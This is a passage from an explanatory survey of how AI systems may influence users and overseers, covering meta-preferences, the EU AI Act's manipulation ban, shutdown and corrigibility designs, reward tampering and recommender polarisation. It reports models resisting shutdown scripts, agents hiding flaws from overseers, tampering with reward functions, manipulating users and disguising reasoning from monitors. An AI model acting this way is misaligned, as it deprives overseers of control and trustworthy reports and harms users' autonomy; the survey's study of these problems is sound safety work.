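Ashton and Franklin argue that the missing information is what people want to want. They call a preference about another preference a "meta-preference". For example, someone may like a film but wish they didn't. People also have preferences about what they will like in future. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People also care how their preferences change. Most are happy to acquire a taste by learning or trying things for themselves, but not by having someone else influence them without permission.

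This would explain why the tutor and the conspiracy feed seem so different. A pupil who signs up for Spanish lessons may well hope to come to enjoy Spanish, whereas Bob never wanted to become a conspiracy theorist. Ashton and Franklin use the same point against purely causal remedies, which penalise a system for shifting preferences or stop it from using them as a means. A recommender may cause both welcome and unwelcome changes, so a rule based only on causation can't separate them.

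They suggest that a recommender could tell users how a recommendation is likely to change them, and ask their permission before showing it. Film classifications already warn viewers about content in a similar way. The recommender could also show users what it thinks they like. Somebody who had watched a few 1970s musicals could then say whether this was a real interest or an anomaly.

Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could get around this by changing the user's meta-preferences as well. They expect these to be more stable than ordinary preferences. Walking past a fast-food restaurant may change what somebody wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish too. They say it is unknown how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences. Alice's assistant is a worrying example, because it soothed away her concern about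 her health, which was her reason for wanting to resist fast food.

Adding further levels of preference doesn't help much. Ashton and Franklin allow preferences about meta-preferences, and so on without limit, but a system could in principle influence any level. Asking users for consent also has a problem, because a recommender can warn them accurately only if it can predict how each post will change them, and it can then pick posts in order to change them.

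In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues call questions about meta-preferences a promising direction but raise two more difficulties. A platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, but it has a financial interest in ignoring the answer. Respecting some meta-preferences may also be unethical, for instance if a user wants a feed that strengthens his hatred of his neighbours. Carroll and colleagues also mention asking users afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed, though Bob the conspiracy theorist would presumably approve of how he has changed.

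Meta-preferences therefore seem most useful when people stated them before the system had much chance to influence them, and when they haven't changed since. If a person's earlier and later answers conflict, the designer must again choose which version of the person to follow. Carroll and colleagues take a compatible view in their 2024 paper, writing that their reward functions can express preferences about influence only indirectly, and that letting people score the change from one set of wants to another might capture legitimacy better.

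### Objective and effect in EU law

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems without settling these questions. Article 5(1)(a) has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Somebody places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
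2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision that those people would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

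*Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

The third condition covers an objective or an effect, so if the distortion happened, a regulator doesn't have to show that anyone or anything aimed at it. For this condition, it doesn't matter whether the feed in the earlier click examples agitates people because agitation earns clicks or only as a side effect. The European Commission also requires a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to actual or likely harm.

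Under the second condition, manipulative techniques must be "purposefully" manipulative. The Commission takes this to mean techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy and free choice. The ban can apply even if neither the company nor the system intends harm, and even if no human intended any manipulation. The guidelines give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because its training data contain many instances of them, and cite the 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues. Another example is a system that learns to "game" human feedback.

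However, the guidelines exclude manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", if the company has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The imitating language model's guilt-tripping could arguably count as incidental or not. The model learned it from its data, as in the Commission's example, but its training never rewarded it for the effect on a user. An instrumental control incentive would be useful evidence that a technique isn't incidental. The absence of one would be much weaker evidence that the technique is incidental, because the Commission's example of learning from data doesn't require such an incentive.

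Under the law, manipulation doesn't have to be secret. The European Commission explains that the ban also covers people who notice an attempt to influence them but can't control or resist it. This is closer to Ashton and Franklin's view than to the view in the 2023 paper. So the person with the midnight streak could be a victim of a manipulative technique, although the ban would apply only if there were significant harm.

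The Act's test also concerns people's decisions rather than their preferences. A court must consider whether they could still make an informed choice, so it wouldn't normally have to decide whether the earlier or the later Bob has better tastes. If his opinions changed slowly and he never made a harmful decision because of it, Article 5(1)(a) wouldn't apply. It wouldn't apply to the language tutor for the same reason. A court must still find the right comparison, though, by working out what somebody would have decided without the technique. This may be difficult after years of using the same feed.

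Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission cites the size of these fines and the interference with other people's freedoms as reasons to interpret the prohibitions narrowly.

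## Influence on instructions and feedback

Users also direct agents by stopping them, correcting them or rating their work. If these messages affect an agent's utility, the agent may have an incentive to influence what the user says. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) give the example of a future chatbot whose training rewards the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to shut down. It might also ignore a shutdown request, for instance by opening a new chat window.

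A diagram of an agent influencing a user's instruction about shutdown needs two decisions. The first affects what the user sees or believes, and so affects the instruction. The agent observes the instruction before making the second decision, which affects whether it shuts down and therefore its utility. Because a path runs from the first decision through the instruction to utility, the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the instruction at the first decision. It admits none at the second, because the user has already given the instruction by then.

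### Obeying an instruction and leaving it alone

An obedient agent follows its instructions, which requires a response incentive on them. An agent that leaves its instructions alone has no instrumental control incentive on them. These properties can conflict because obedience supplies one link in the path from the agent's actions, through the instructions, to its utility. An agent that ignored every request to stop would gain nothing by preventing those requests, unless they affected its utility in some other way. Training it to obey can give it a reason to control what the user asks for.

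*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small grid. An agent has to reach a target, and on the way it crosses a tile that sometimes triggers a request to shut down. A button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. By default, the best policy is to walk straight to the target and refuse any request. If the designers forbid refusals, the best policy is to detour to press the button first. If they reward the agent for accepting requests, the agent can gain by returning to the tile until a request is triggered.

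Nate Soares and colleagues covered both properties in 2015 when they introduced the term "corrigible". According to Carey and Everitt, a corrigible agent in this sense

- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off,
- doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them,
- tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least reports that they have broken, and
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even if it modifies itself or creates new agents.

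An experiment can test whether a model complies with being shut down without testing whether it would try to talk a person out of stopping it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes one such experiment, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models were told that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. A prompt telling them to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

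### A shutdown example

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task and 0 if its overseer stops it. Half of the agent's plans contain a serious flaw, and an overseer who knows about the flaw will stop the agent. The agent can report honestly, or it can give up 1 point to hide the relevant information, in which case the overseer never stops it. It must choose before it knows whether the plan is flawed.

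The agent averages 5 if it is honest and 9 if it withholds information. If the overseer had instructed the withholding agent as though it had been honest, the agent would still have lost 1 but would have finished only half the time, for an average of 4. Since 4 differs from 9, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the instruction.

A natural remedy is to pay the agent when the overseer stops it. Stuart Armstrong proposed this approach in 2010 under the name "utility indifference", and Soares and colleagues developed it in 2015. To see why the payment has to be exact, suppose that the agent can also raise a false alarm, which costs 1 and makes the overseer stop it every time:

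| Payment if stopped | Honesty | Withholding | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −1 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 14 | 12 | 9 | 13 |

If the reward for being stopped is too low, the agent gains by preventing the stop, and if it is too high, the agent gains by causing one. Honesty is the best option for any reward between 8 and 12, but only a reward of exactly 10 removes the incentive to influence the stop. At 9, for example, an honest agent earns 9.5 but would earn 10 if the overseer never stopped it. The formal incentive remains, but the agent would lose more by withholding information (1) than it would gain by avoiding the stop (0.5).

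In general, the payment is the difference between two expectations:

$$E_{\pi}[R^N \mid \text{continue}] - E_{\pi}[R^S \mid \text{stop}].$$

Here $R^N$ is the agent's normal reward and $R^S$ is a separate reward that encourages it to shut down when told to. The compensating term makes stopping worth as much as continuing. As a result, Carey and Everitt explain, the agent makes its first decision as though a stop instruction cannot occur. This removes the instrumental control incentive on the instruction.

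### What indifference leaves out

An indifferent agent has no reason either to inform the overseer or to keep the overseer uninformed. Suppose that writing an honest report reduces the agent's reward by 1, while staying silent leaves it unchanged. With the compensating reward in place, the agent gets 9 for reporting and 10 for staying silent, whether or not the overseer stops it. The agent therefore stays silent, and the overseer misses the flaw. The silence influences the overseer's instruction only as a side effect of saving effort, but the result for the overseer is the same as if the agent had withheld the information deliberately.

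Carey and Everitt construct a similar case in which the agent can manipulate a person who may or may not want it to shut down. The indifferent agent manipulates the person and then obeys their instruction. Because the manipulated person sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they need, their average utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down.

Soares and colleagues also found that an indifferent agent need not preserve equipment it would use only during a shutdown, and need not avoid creating other agents that resist correction. Suppose our agent can hand its task to a helper program that nobody can stop, and that doing so saves effort and raises the reward for finishing from 10 to 11. An agent that plans as though it will never be stopped will use the helper.

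Jessica Taylor's "causal indifference", from 2016, fixes this problem. It scores the agent in two imagined situations, whatever the agent did to influence the instruction:

$$E_{\pi}[R^N \mid do(\text{continue})] + E_{\pi}[R^S \mid do(\text{stop})].$$

If $R^S$ subtracts a penalty *k* when the agent or its helper keeps running after a stop, using the helper scores 11 − *k*, while doing the task directly scores 10, so any penalty above 1 makes the agent avoid the helper. The agent still doesn't write the report, because the formula sets the instruction from outside in both situations and better information for the overseer can't improve the agent's score.

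### Changing the feedback

A user may want to correct an agent's goals rather than stop it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) examine agents that can interfere with such corrections. They call it "feedback tampering" when an agent influences how people train or update its reward function. They distinguish this from fooling the reward function with false inputs, as a self-driving car would if it exploited a GPS bug to appear to have arrived.

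In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly starts out giving +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the values of rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

Suppose that three rocks and two diamonds are within reach and the goal area has room for all of them. At each time step, the original reward function gives 3 for collecting only the rocks, and the corrected one gives 2 for collecting only the diamonds. If the agent makes the reward positive for both rocks and diamonds, it can get 5. A standard reinforcement learning agent therefore has an incentive to change the reward function. Even without the special tiles, it would gain by avoiding the user, because it would keep the original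 function and get 3 instead of 2.

The same reasoning applies if the feedback comes from a user the agent can influence. A system might earn higher ratings by making its users easier to please. A later section covers assistants trained on user ratings.

One solution, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is for the agent to judge future outcomes by its current reward function. An agent that currently values only rocks then gains nothing from having its reward function changed to reward diamonds too. But it may still avoid the user, because after a correction it would collect two diamonds, which its current reward function scores at −2, instead of rocks worth 3. Like a shutdown instruction, the correction would change the agent's later behaviour.

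Everitt and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if the agent plans as though its current reward function will govern all its future actions. They call such an agent "TI-ignoring" (TI stands for time inconsistency) because it ignores the possibility that its goals will change. In the example, it neither avoids the user nor steps on the special tiles, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

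This design has drawbacks. The agent doesn't plan for the correction, so it may push rocks into the goal area and later have to remove them to make room for diamonds. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage. Like the indifferent agent, it has no reason to seek the correction, so it would presumably take a shorter route that bypassed the user.

Other designs give the agent a reason to learn from the user. In "direct learning", the agent's goal is the reward function that the user intends. The agent doesn't know this function, so it treats feedback as evidence about it. Tampering with the feedback would only make the evidence worse, so the agent in the example goes to the user as soon as possible, provided it knows that the user is trustworthy.

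Designers must specify how feedback relates to what the user intends, because the agent never observes the intended rewards and so can't learn this relationship from its data. If the designers get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues point out that an incentive to gather information can also be harmful, since an agent might forcefully interrogate a user to learn more about their preferences.

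A "counterfactual" agent instead maximises the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the example, the safe policy could be to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have chosen to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Manipulating the actual user doesn't change this prediction. But the agent has to predict the feedback accurately, and it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy.

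| Design | Incentive on the feedback | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | To change it in whatever way raises reward | Users lose the ability to correct it |
| Current reward function, anticipating changes | To prevent corrections | It may keep a mistaken goal |
| Current reward function, ignoring changes | None | It doesn't prepare for corrections or seek them |
| Direct learning | To make it more informative | It may dismiss valid corrections if designers misdescribe how feedback works |
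| Counterfactual reward function | To make it more informative about what the user would have said | It may ignore corrections that the safe policy wouldn't have prompted |

These results require, among other things, that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect the function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues also assume a fixed intended task. In direct learning, no arrow runs from the agent's actions to what the user really wants, so the agent can corrupt the evidence about those wants but cannot change them. The designs therefore don't solve the previous section's problem of Bob, whose wants do change.

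### Three conditions that protect the user

Removing an incentive to influence instructions doesn't guarantee that the user will be safe, as the silent agent shows. Carey and Everitt therefore start from the user's utility and ask what the agent and the user must do to protect it. Their model has the same two decisions as the diagram above, instruction and shutdown, but its final node is the user's utility. They call this a shutdown problem, and Carey later calls it a shutdown game.

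They count a policy as beneficial if the user's expected utility is at least 0, where 0 stands for a neutral outcome. Three conditions together guarantee this:

- **Obedience:** if the user asks the agent to shut down, it certainly does, along with any agents it has created.
- **Vigilance:** the user asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they have observed, they should expect to do better with one than without one.
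- **Caution:** on average, shutting the agent down would leave the user with a utility of at least 0.

If *U* is the user's utility, *o* is what the user has observed, and $U_{\text{stop}}$ is the utility that would result from shutting the agent down, vigilance means that the user asks for a shutdown whenever

$$E_{\pi}[U \mid o] < E_{\pi}[U_{\text{stop}} \mid o].$$

The proof divides the user's possible observations by whether the inequality holds. If it holds, a vigilant user asks for a shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the user gets the utility of a shutdown. If it doesn't, letting the agent follow its policy is expected to be at least as good as a shutdown. The user therefore does at least as well on average as if the agent always shut down. Caution ensures that always shutting down would give an average utility of at least 0, so the user's actual average is also at least 0.

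We can apply this to the earlier shutdown example by giving the user some utilities. Suppose a sound plan is worth 4 to the user, a flawed plan −6, and a shutdown 0. If the agent is honest and obedient, the user gets 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. Without one of the conditions, the average can fall to −1:

- If the agent isn't obedient, it carries out flawed plans even when the user asks it to stop.
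- If the user isn't vigilant, nobody asks it to stop.
- If the agent isn't cautious, it might make itself indispensable, so that shutting it down would cost the user 8. Even a vigilant user would then let a flawed plan go ahead, because −6 is better than −8.

Vigilance depends on what the user has observed, so a vigilant user can still let a flawed plan continue. Suppose sound and flawed plans are equally likely, a sound plan is worth 6, a flawed one −4, and shutdown 0. A user who can't tell the plans apart expects an average of 1 from letting the agent continue, so they count as vigilant without ever asking for a shutdown. The agent can therefore hide every flaw and still meet all three conditions. The user's average of 1 is beneficial by the definition, but it is less than the 3 they would get from an honest agent.

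Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withholding information. The example suggests that this claim is too strong if we take the definition literally. The conditions prevent expected net harm, but they don't guarantee that the user has the information to make the best choice.

The conditions also permit manipulation unrelated to shutdown. Carey and Everitt mention an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. A vigilant user might rightly let it continue, because the cure outweighs the harm from the manipulation.

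### Being helpful without being obedient

An agent could also protect its user by working out when it should shut down, without relying on instructions. Carey and Everitt call this "shutdown alignment". It doesn't require constant supervision, but it can leave the user without control.

In one chatbot example, the user is equally likely to value the conversation at +1 or −1, and stopping is worth 0. A chatbot that obeys any request and doesn't manipulate the user gives the user an average of 1/2. A chatbot that manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask, also gives an average of 1/2, because it always stops when it should.

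The policies differ if the user's values change. If the user comes to care only about the chatbot doing what they say, the second policy gives them −1. An agent is "non-obstructive" if the user still does at least as well as they would if the agent shut down, even after such changes in their values and behaviour. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy has this property for every change that preserves vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. The result supports Alex Turner and Michael Dennis's suggestion that non-obstruction is a reason to want corrigible agents.

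### Which methods meet the conditions?

Carey and Everitt compare four methods. One is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries to maximise the user's utility while learning what the user values. Another is their own proposal, constrained optimisation, in which the agent chooses the policy with the highest reward from those that meet all three conditions.

| Method | What it achieves | What has to be true |
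|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Caution, vigilance and obedience to instructions the user actually gives | Indifference is enough to ensure vigilance; the agent's first decision never removes its ability to obey; both instructions are always possible; a shutdown never leaves the user below 0 on average |
| Causal indifference | All three conditions | Indifference is enough to ensure vigilance and caution; some policy is obedient |
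| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Shutdown alignment | The agent knows the user's values and what the user has observed; it can control its own shutdown; the user never asks for a shutdown they don't need |
| Constrained optimisation | All three conditions | Some policy meets them, and the agent can tell which policies do |

For both kinds of indifference, the first requirement assumes much of what a designer would want to prove. An agent that stays silent to save effort is indifferent to the instruction, but its silence can leave the user unaware of a flaw that should prompt a shutdown.

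Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning gives the agent a reason to find out what the user wants, but it can fail if the agent starts with mistaken beliefs. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that can manipulate a user into misreporting their preferences. If the agent knows how manipulation distorts the reports, it can correct for the distortion and still choose the right action. But if it is wrong about the distortion, its correction leads it to the wrong action. The user can't easily fix the mistake by giving more instructions, because the agent misinterprets those too.

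Constrained optimisation is circular because checking for vigilance and caution requires the user's true utility function, and a designer who had that function could tell the agent to maximise it. Carey and Everitt therefore treat these conditions as a target for approximate methods. For example, other AI systems could help the user stay vigilant by debating the merits of a plan, and penalties for large or irreversible effects could encourage caution. Carey and Everitt add that it is unclear what should count as shutdown for a system that runs an electricity network, because switching it off suddenly could be dangerous.

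### Newer proposals

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a more general impossibility result. It considers agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less. The paper states that no single reward function can make such agents meet all of the 2015 corrigibility criteria across a broad class of environments. It instead proposes several reward functions in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards. If keeping the overseer informed ranked above the task, our agent would write its report no matter how much effort staying silent would save. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also supports utilities of this kind, in which no amount of one good can outweigh another.

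A strict ranking works only if designers can specify what ranks first. Hudson argues that they can't list every way an agent might block a correction, because there may be too many, or the agent may notice some that they missed. Hudson instead proposes giving the agent a way to refuse corrections without penalty, and then removing any reason to use it. The agent's new score for an action is the score it would expect under its original goal if it took that action and refused all corrections. It gets this new score whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus, *δ*, if it accepts.

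In the original shutdown example, where honesty is free and withholding costs 1, the scores are:

| Action | Original goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly and refuse any stop | 10 | 10 |
| Report honestly and accept a stop | 5 | 10 + *δ* |
| Withhold information and refuse any stop | 9 | 9 |
| Withhold information and accept a stop | 9 | 9 + *δ* |

The best action is now to report honestly and accept a stop. Withholding information carries a penalty of 1 and achieves nothing that refusing without a penalty wouldn't. Hudson proves that the agent performs no worse under the new goal before a correction arrives, assuming that an action has the same consequences whichever goal the agent has. The impossibility result doesn't seem to rule this out, because Hudson's agent maximises only its immediate score, not a discounted sum. The method produced the intended behaviour in grid experiments.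 When applied through prompts, it also greatly reduced how often language models disguised their written reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down.

The method still doesn't make the agent write a report that lowers its score. If reporting lowers the score by 1, the agent scores 10 + *δ* by staying silent and 9 + *δ* by reporting. Hudson acknowledges that the method doesn't discourage the agent from blocking corrections in ways that don't lower its score, and that any reason to keep people informed would have to come from the original goal.

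Elliott Thornley proposes an agent that compares only outcomes of the same length. In our example, it would prefer honesty to withholding, because withholding leaves it worse off by 1 whether it runs to the end or stops early. Since it has no preference between a long run and a short one, it has no reason to accept that loss to avoid stopping early. Thorstad objects that this indifference makes the agent less useful. In one of his examples, an agent can extend a game from two steps to five to collect more coins. An agent trained to be neutral about length chooses the longer game only half the time, however many extra coins it could collect.

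Thorstad also questions whether the problem is as hard as such proposals assume. Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by continuing will try to prevent a shutdown. Thorstad replies that the theorem describes what the agent prefers before anyone asks it to stop. A request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful, so an agent that cares about harm may prefer to stop once it is asked.

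This reply works for agents whose goals include the user's interests. It doesn't work for the agent in the shutdown example, which earns 10 for finishing even a flawed plan, so a shutdown request doesn't make finishing less attractive. That agent also acts before any request, by withholding the information that would prompt one. Thorstad argues that nobody has shown that advanced systems will have such narrow goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a related disagreement over whether training tends to produce agents that accept correction or agents that guard their goals, and finds no result that settles it.

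## Evidence from recommender systems

When a recommender changes a user's opinion, any extra clicks that result may come later. Its incentive to change opinions therefore depends on its training horizon, which is how far into the future clicks still count towards the score for the current recommendation.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a platform picks one post today and one tomorrow. A provocative post gets fewer clicks today than a calm one, but it agitates the user, who then clicks more tomorrow:

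| Post shown today | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Provocative | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The calm post is the best choice if only today's clicks count, but the provocative post is best if tomorrow's clicks count too. The user reacts the same way in both cases, and the same chain of arrows runs from today's post through tonight's opinion to tomorrow's clicks. But the path test requires the chain to end at a utility node, and tomorrow's clicks are a utility node only if they count towards the score for today's choice.

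In reinforcement learning, the horizon usually depends on a discount factor, $\gamma$, between 0 and 1. Tomorrow's reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as today's, the next day's counts $\gamma^2$ times as much, and so on. In the example, the provocative post is better if $0.3 + 0.8\gamma > 0.5 + 0.5\gamma$, or $\gamma > 2/3$. The instrumental control incentive on tonight's opinion exists for any $\gamma$ above 0, because tomorrow's clicks depend on that opinion. But the incentive changes which post the system shows only if $\gamma$ is above two-thirds. Researchers call a system with $\gamma = 0$ "myopic".

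Myopic training does not prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. In the earlier click examples, the post agitated users before they decided whether to click, so even a system scored on a single click had an incentive to agitate them. A myopic system can also change users' opinions as a side effect of showing whatever gets the most clicks now.

### Polarising users early

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, derive a recommender's diagram from the kind of Markov decision process engineers use to train recommenders. The state is the platform's record of the user, such as the number of clicks on each topic in the last hour, six hours and day. The action is a recommendation, and the reward depends on how the record changes, for instance whether the user clicks.

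If the diagram contains only these variables, every path from a recommendation to a reward runs through the click record, which designers want the system to improve. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that such a diagram leaves out interests that the record doesn't capture. Two students might have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because he is interested in politics and the other because he noticed his friends in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but the first is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs a node for these interests, with an arrow to later clicks. It also needs an arrow from recommendations to later interests, since what people read can change what interests them.

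A path now runs from a recommendation through the user's later interests to later clicks, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on those interests. In this model, a recommendation can change the user's interests only from the next recommendation onward. A myopic recommender, which maximizes only the reward for the current click, would therefore have no such incentive.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the system could increase its reward by influencing the user's interests. A system "exploits" user tampering if the same training would have produced a different policy had recommendations not affected interests. This is close to asking what a platform would do if it gained nothing from its influence. The definition is broader than the word "tampering" suggests, since it also covers a recommender that varies its posts so that users don't get bored with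 a topic.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning recommender on simulated users to see whether it would learn to exploit them. It makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and gets a reward of 1 for every click. The discount factor is 0.999, so later clicks count almost as much as early ones. A "strong left" user at first clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Each right-wing post multiplies this user's chance of clicking on later left-wing posts by a factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, and centrists don't change.

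Suppose the factor is exactly 1.1. Showing a right-wing post then reduces expected clicks by 0.3, because this user would click on it with probability 0.1 and on a left-wing post with probability 0.4. But it also raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing post from 0.40 to 0.44. The gain exceeds the loss if at least eight left-wing posts follow, so a recommender that optimized clicks only five posts ahead wouldn't show the right-wing post.

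The trained recommender behaved much as this calculation suggests. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the run finding out what they liked. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts for the next quarter and mainly left-wing posts for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it gave centrists what they already preferred. It used the same strategy on types of user that were absent from its training.

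A crude rule earned about as many clicks as the trained recommender. It recommends at random for the first ten posts and then sticks with the source that has had the highest click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training produced deliberate polarisation even though another policy did about as well. But the rule's random phase also polarises people by accident, since about a third of its posts come from the opposing side. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many clicks a recommender would get if it never polarised anyone.

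Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising reaction into their simulated users, so their results show that a recommender can learn to exploit such a reaction, but not that real users react this way. They also used a basic form of Q-learning that provably converges to the optimal policy. Large platforms would need versions based on deep neural networks, which might not find the strategy.

### How an outer loop can lengthen the horizon

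Myopic training looks like a simple remedy. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests how reliable it is. The "shift" is a change that a system causes in its own future data, for example by changing its users. An incentive to cause such a shift is "hidden" if the shift would improve the system's performance but training wouldn't lead the system to cause it.

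One of their tests reduces the problem to a single repeated choice. At each step, the system can invest or not. Investing lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1:

| | Invests now | Doesn't invest now |
|---|---|---|
| Invested last time | 0 | 0.5 |
| Didn't invest last time | −1 | −0.5 |

A system that always invests gets a reward of 0 per step, while one that never invests gets −0.5. But a myopic system should never invest, because investing lowers its immediate reward by 0.5, whatever it did last time. For a recommender, investing would mean showing a post that gets fewer clicks today but makes the user click more tomorrow.

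Systems given ordinary myopic training almost always passed this test by learning not to invest. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from its immediate rewards, but many now invested, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. A copy that was investing had usually invested at the previous step too, so it was already benefiting from that earlier investment when its performance was compared with the others'.

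Investment can also appear without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran a myopic Q-learner 30 times, and in 10 of the runs it learned to invest most of the time. It usually repeated its last choice, so most of its rewards were either 0, for investing after it had just invested, or −0.5, for declining after it had just declined. This made investing look better than it was. Without a specially chosen starting point, however, the Q-learner always learned not to invest.

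A remedy called "context swapping" moves each copy to a different environment at every step, so that another copy benefits from its investments. In the simple tests, this reduced investment to nearly the level seen under ordinary training, although small populations with very frequent replacement still invested up to 20% of the time.

It didn't work in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender learned to predict which article each user would choose. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in articles of that type. Users also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top recommendation interested them. With population-based training, predictions improved faster, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. Once accuracy passed 60%, recommenders with population-based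 training also caused more change than equally accurate ones without it. The user base typically ended up with a single type of user.

This last result shows that a recommender can make its audience easier to predict without changing anyone's mind, if the less predictable people leave. An increase in users' average partisanship would therefore not show that any individual had become more partisan. Krueger and colleagues emphasise that their environment is built to produce such shifts. The experiment tests only whether an outer loop increases them. Their results also held only when the mix of users changed faster than individual users' interests did.

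A company's process for choosing between models may also act as an outer loop. Suppose a platform trains several recommenders to predict the next click, gives each to a separate group of users for a month, and keeps the one with the most clicks. A version that happens to make its users more inclined to click is more likely to be kept. The company has then selected for clicks over a month, even though it trained each version to predict only the next click. To find the time horizon, an analyst therefore needs to know how the company chooses between models as well as how it trains them.

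### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

Another approach keeps the long horizon but measures how a recommender would change its users, and penalises changes that might be unwanted. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this in a simulation based on Stuart Russell's worry that recommenders may make users more predictable. In the simulation, users' choices can become less random if their preferences move to certain areas. Less random users engage more, so the recommender can increase engagement by moving users' preferences to those areas.

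The method starts with logs of what a platform showed its users and what they chose. A neural network estimates each user's current preferences, and an assumed rule converts these estimates into predicted choices. By comparing the predictions with the users' actual choices, the network learns how preferences change. It can then simulate the users' reactions to a recommender that the platform hasn't deployed.

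Deciding which changes to penalise is harder. Carroll and colleagues evaluate the items that users choose by three standards:

- the users' preferences at the time,
- their preferences at the start, and
- the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random.

They use the random recommender as a rough substitute for how people would change if no system were steering them. The penalised objective gives the three standards equal weight. In the paper's notation, if $u_t$ is the user's preferences at time *t*, $\hat{r}_t$ is the value of the chosen item, and "rnd" marks the random recommender, the objective at each step is

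$$\hat{r}_t(u_t) + \hat{r}_t(u_0) + \hat{r}_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}}).$$

The table gives the average totals when the recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves:

| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By starting preferences | By preferences under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
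| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but the items users ended up with had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. It had shifted most users' preferences into one small region of the possible preferences. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less strongly. This was a side effect, because it had no incentive to change preferences to increase later engagement.

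The penalty greatly improved the long-horizon recommender's results on the two added standards. Carroll and colleagues call the drop in engagement slight, but engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is lower than the unpenalised myopic recommender's. A platform that makes its money from engagement might not accept such a drop.

In practice, a platform would have to calculate the penalty with the learned model, because it can't observe its users' preferences directly. When Carroll and colleagues also tested this, the model correctly ranked the penalised long-horizon recommender above the unpenalised one, but it made the unpenalised one look safer than it was. Judged by preferences under random items, one unpenalised recommender had an estimated score of +1.48 and an actual score of −1.83. A platform that trusted the estimated score as well as the ranking could have approved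 a recommender that failed this standard.

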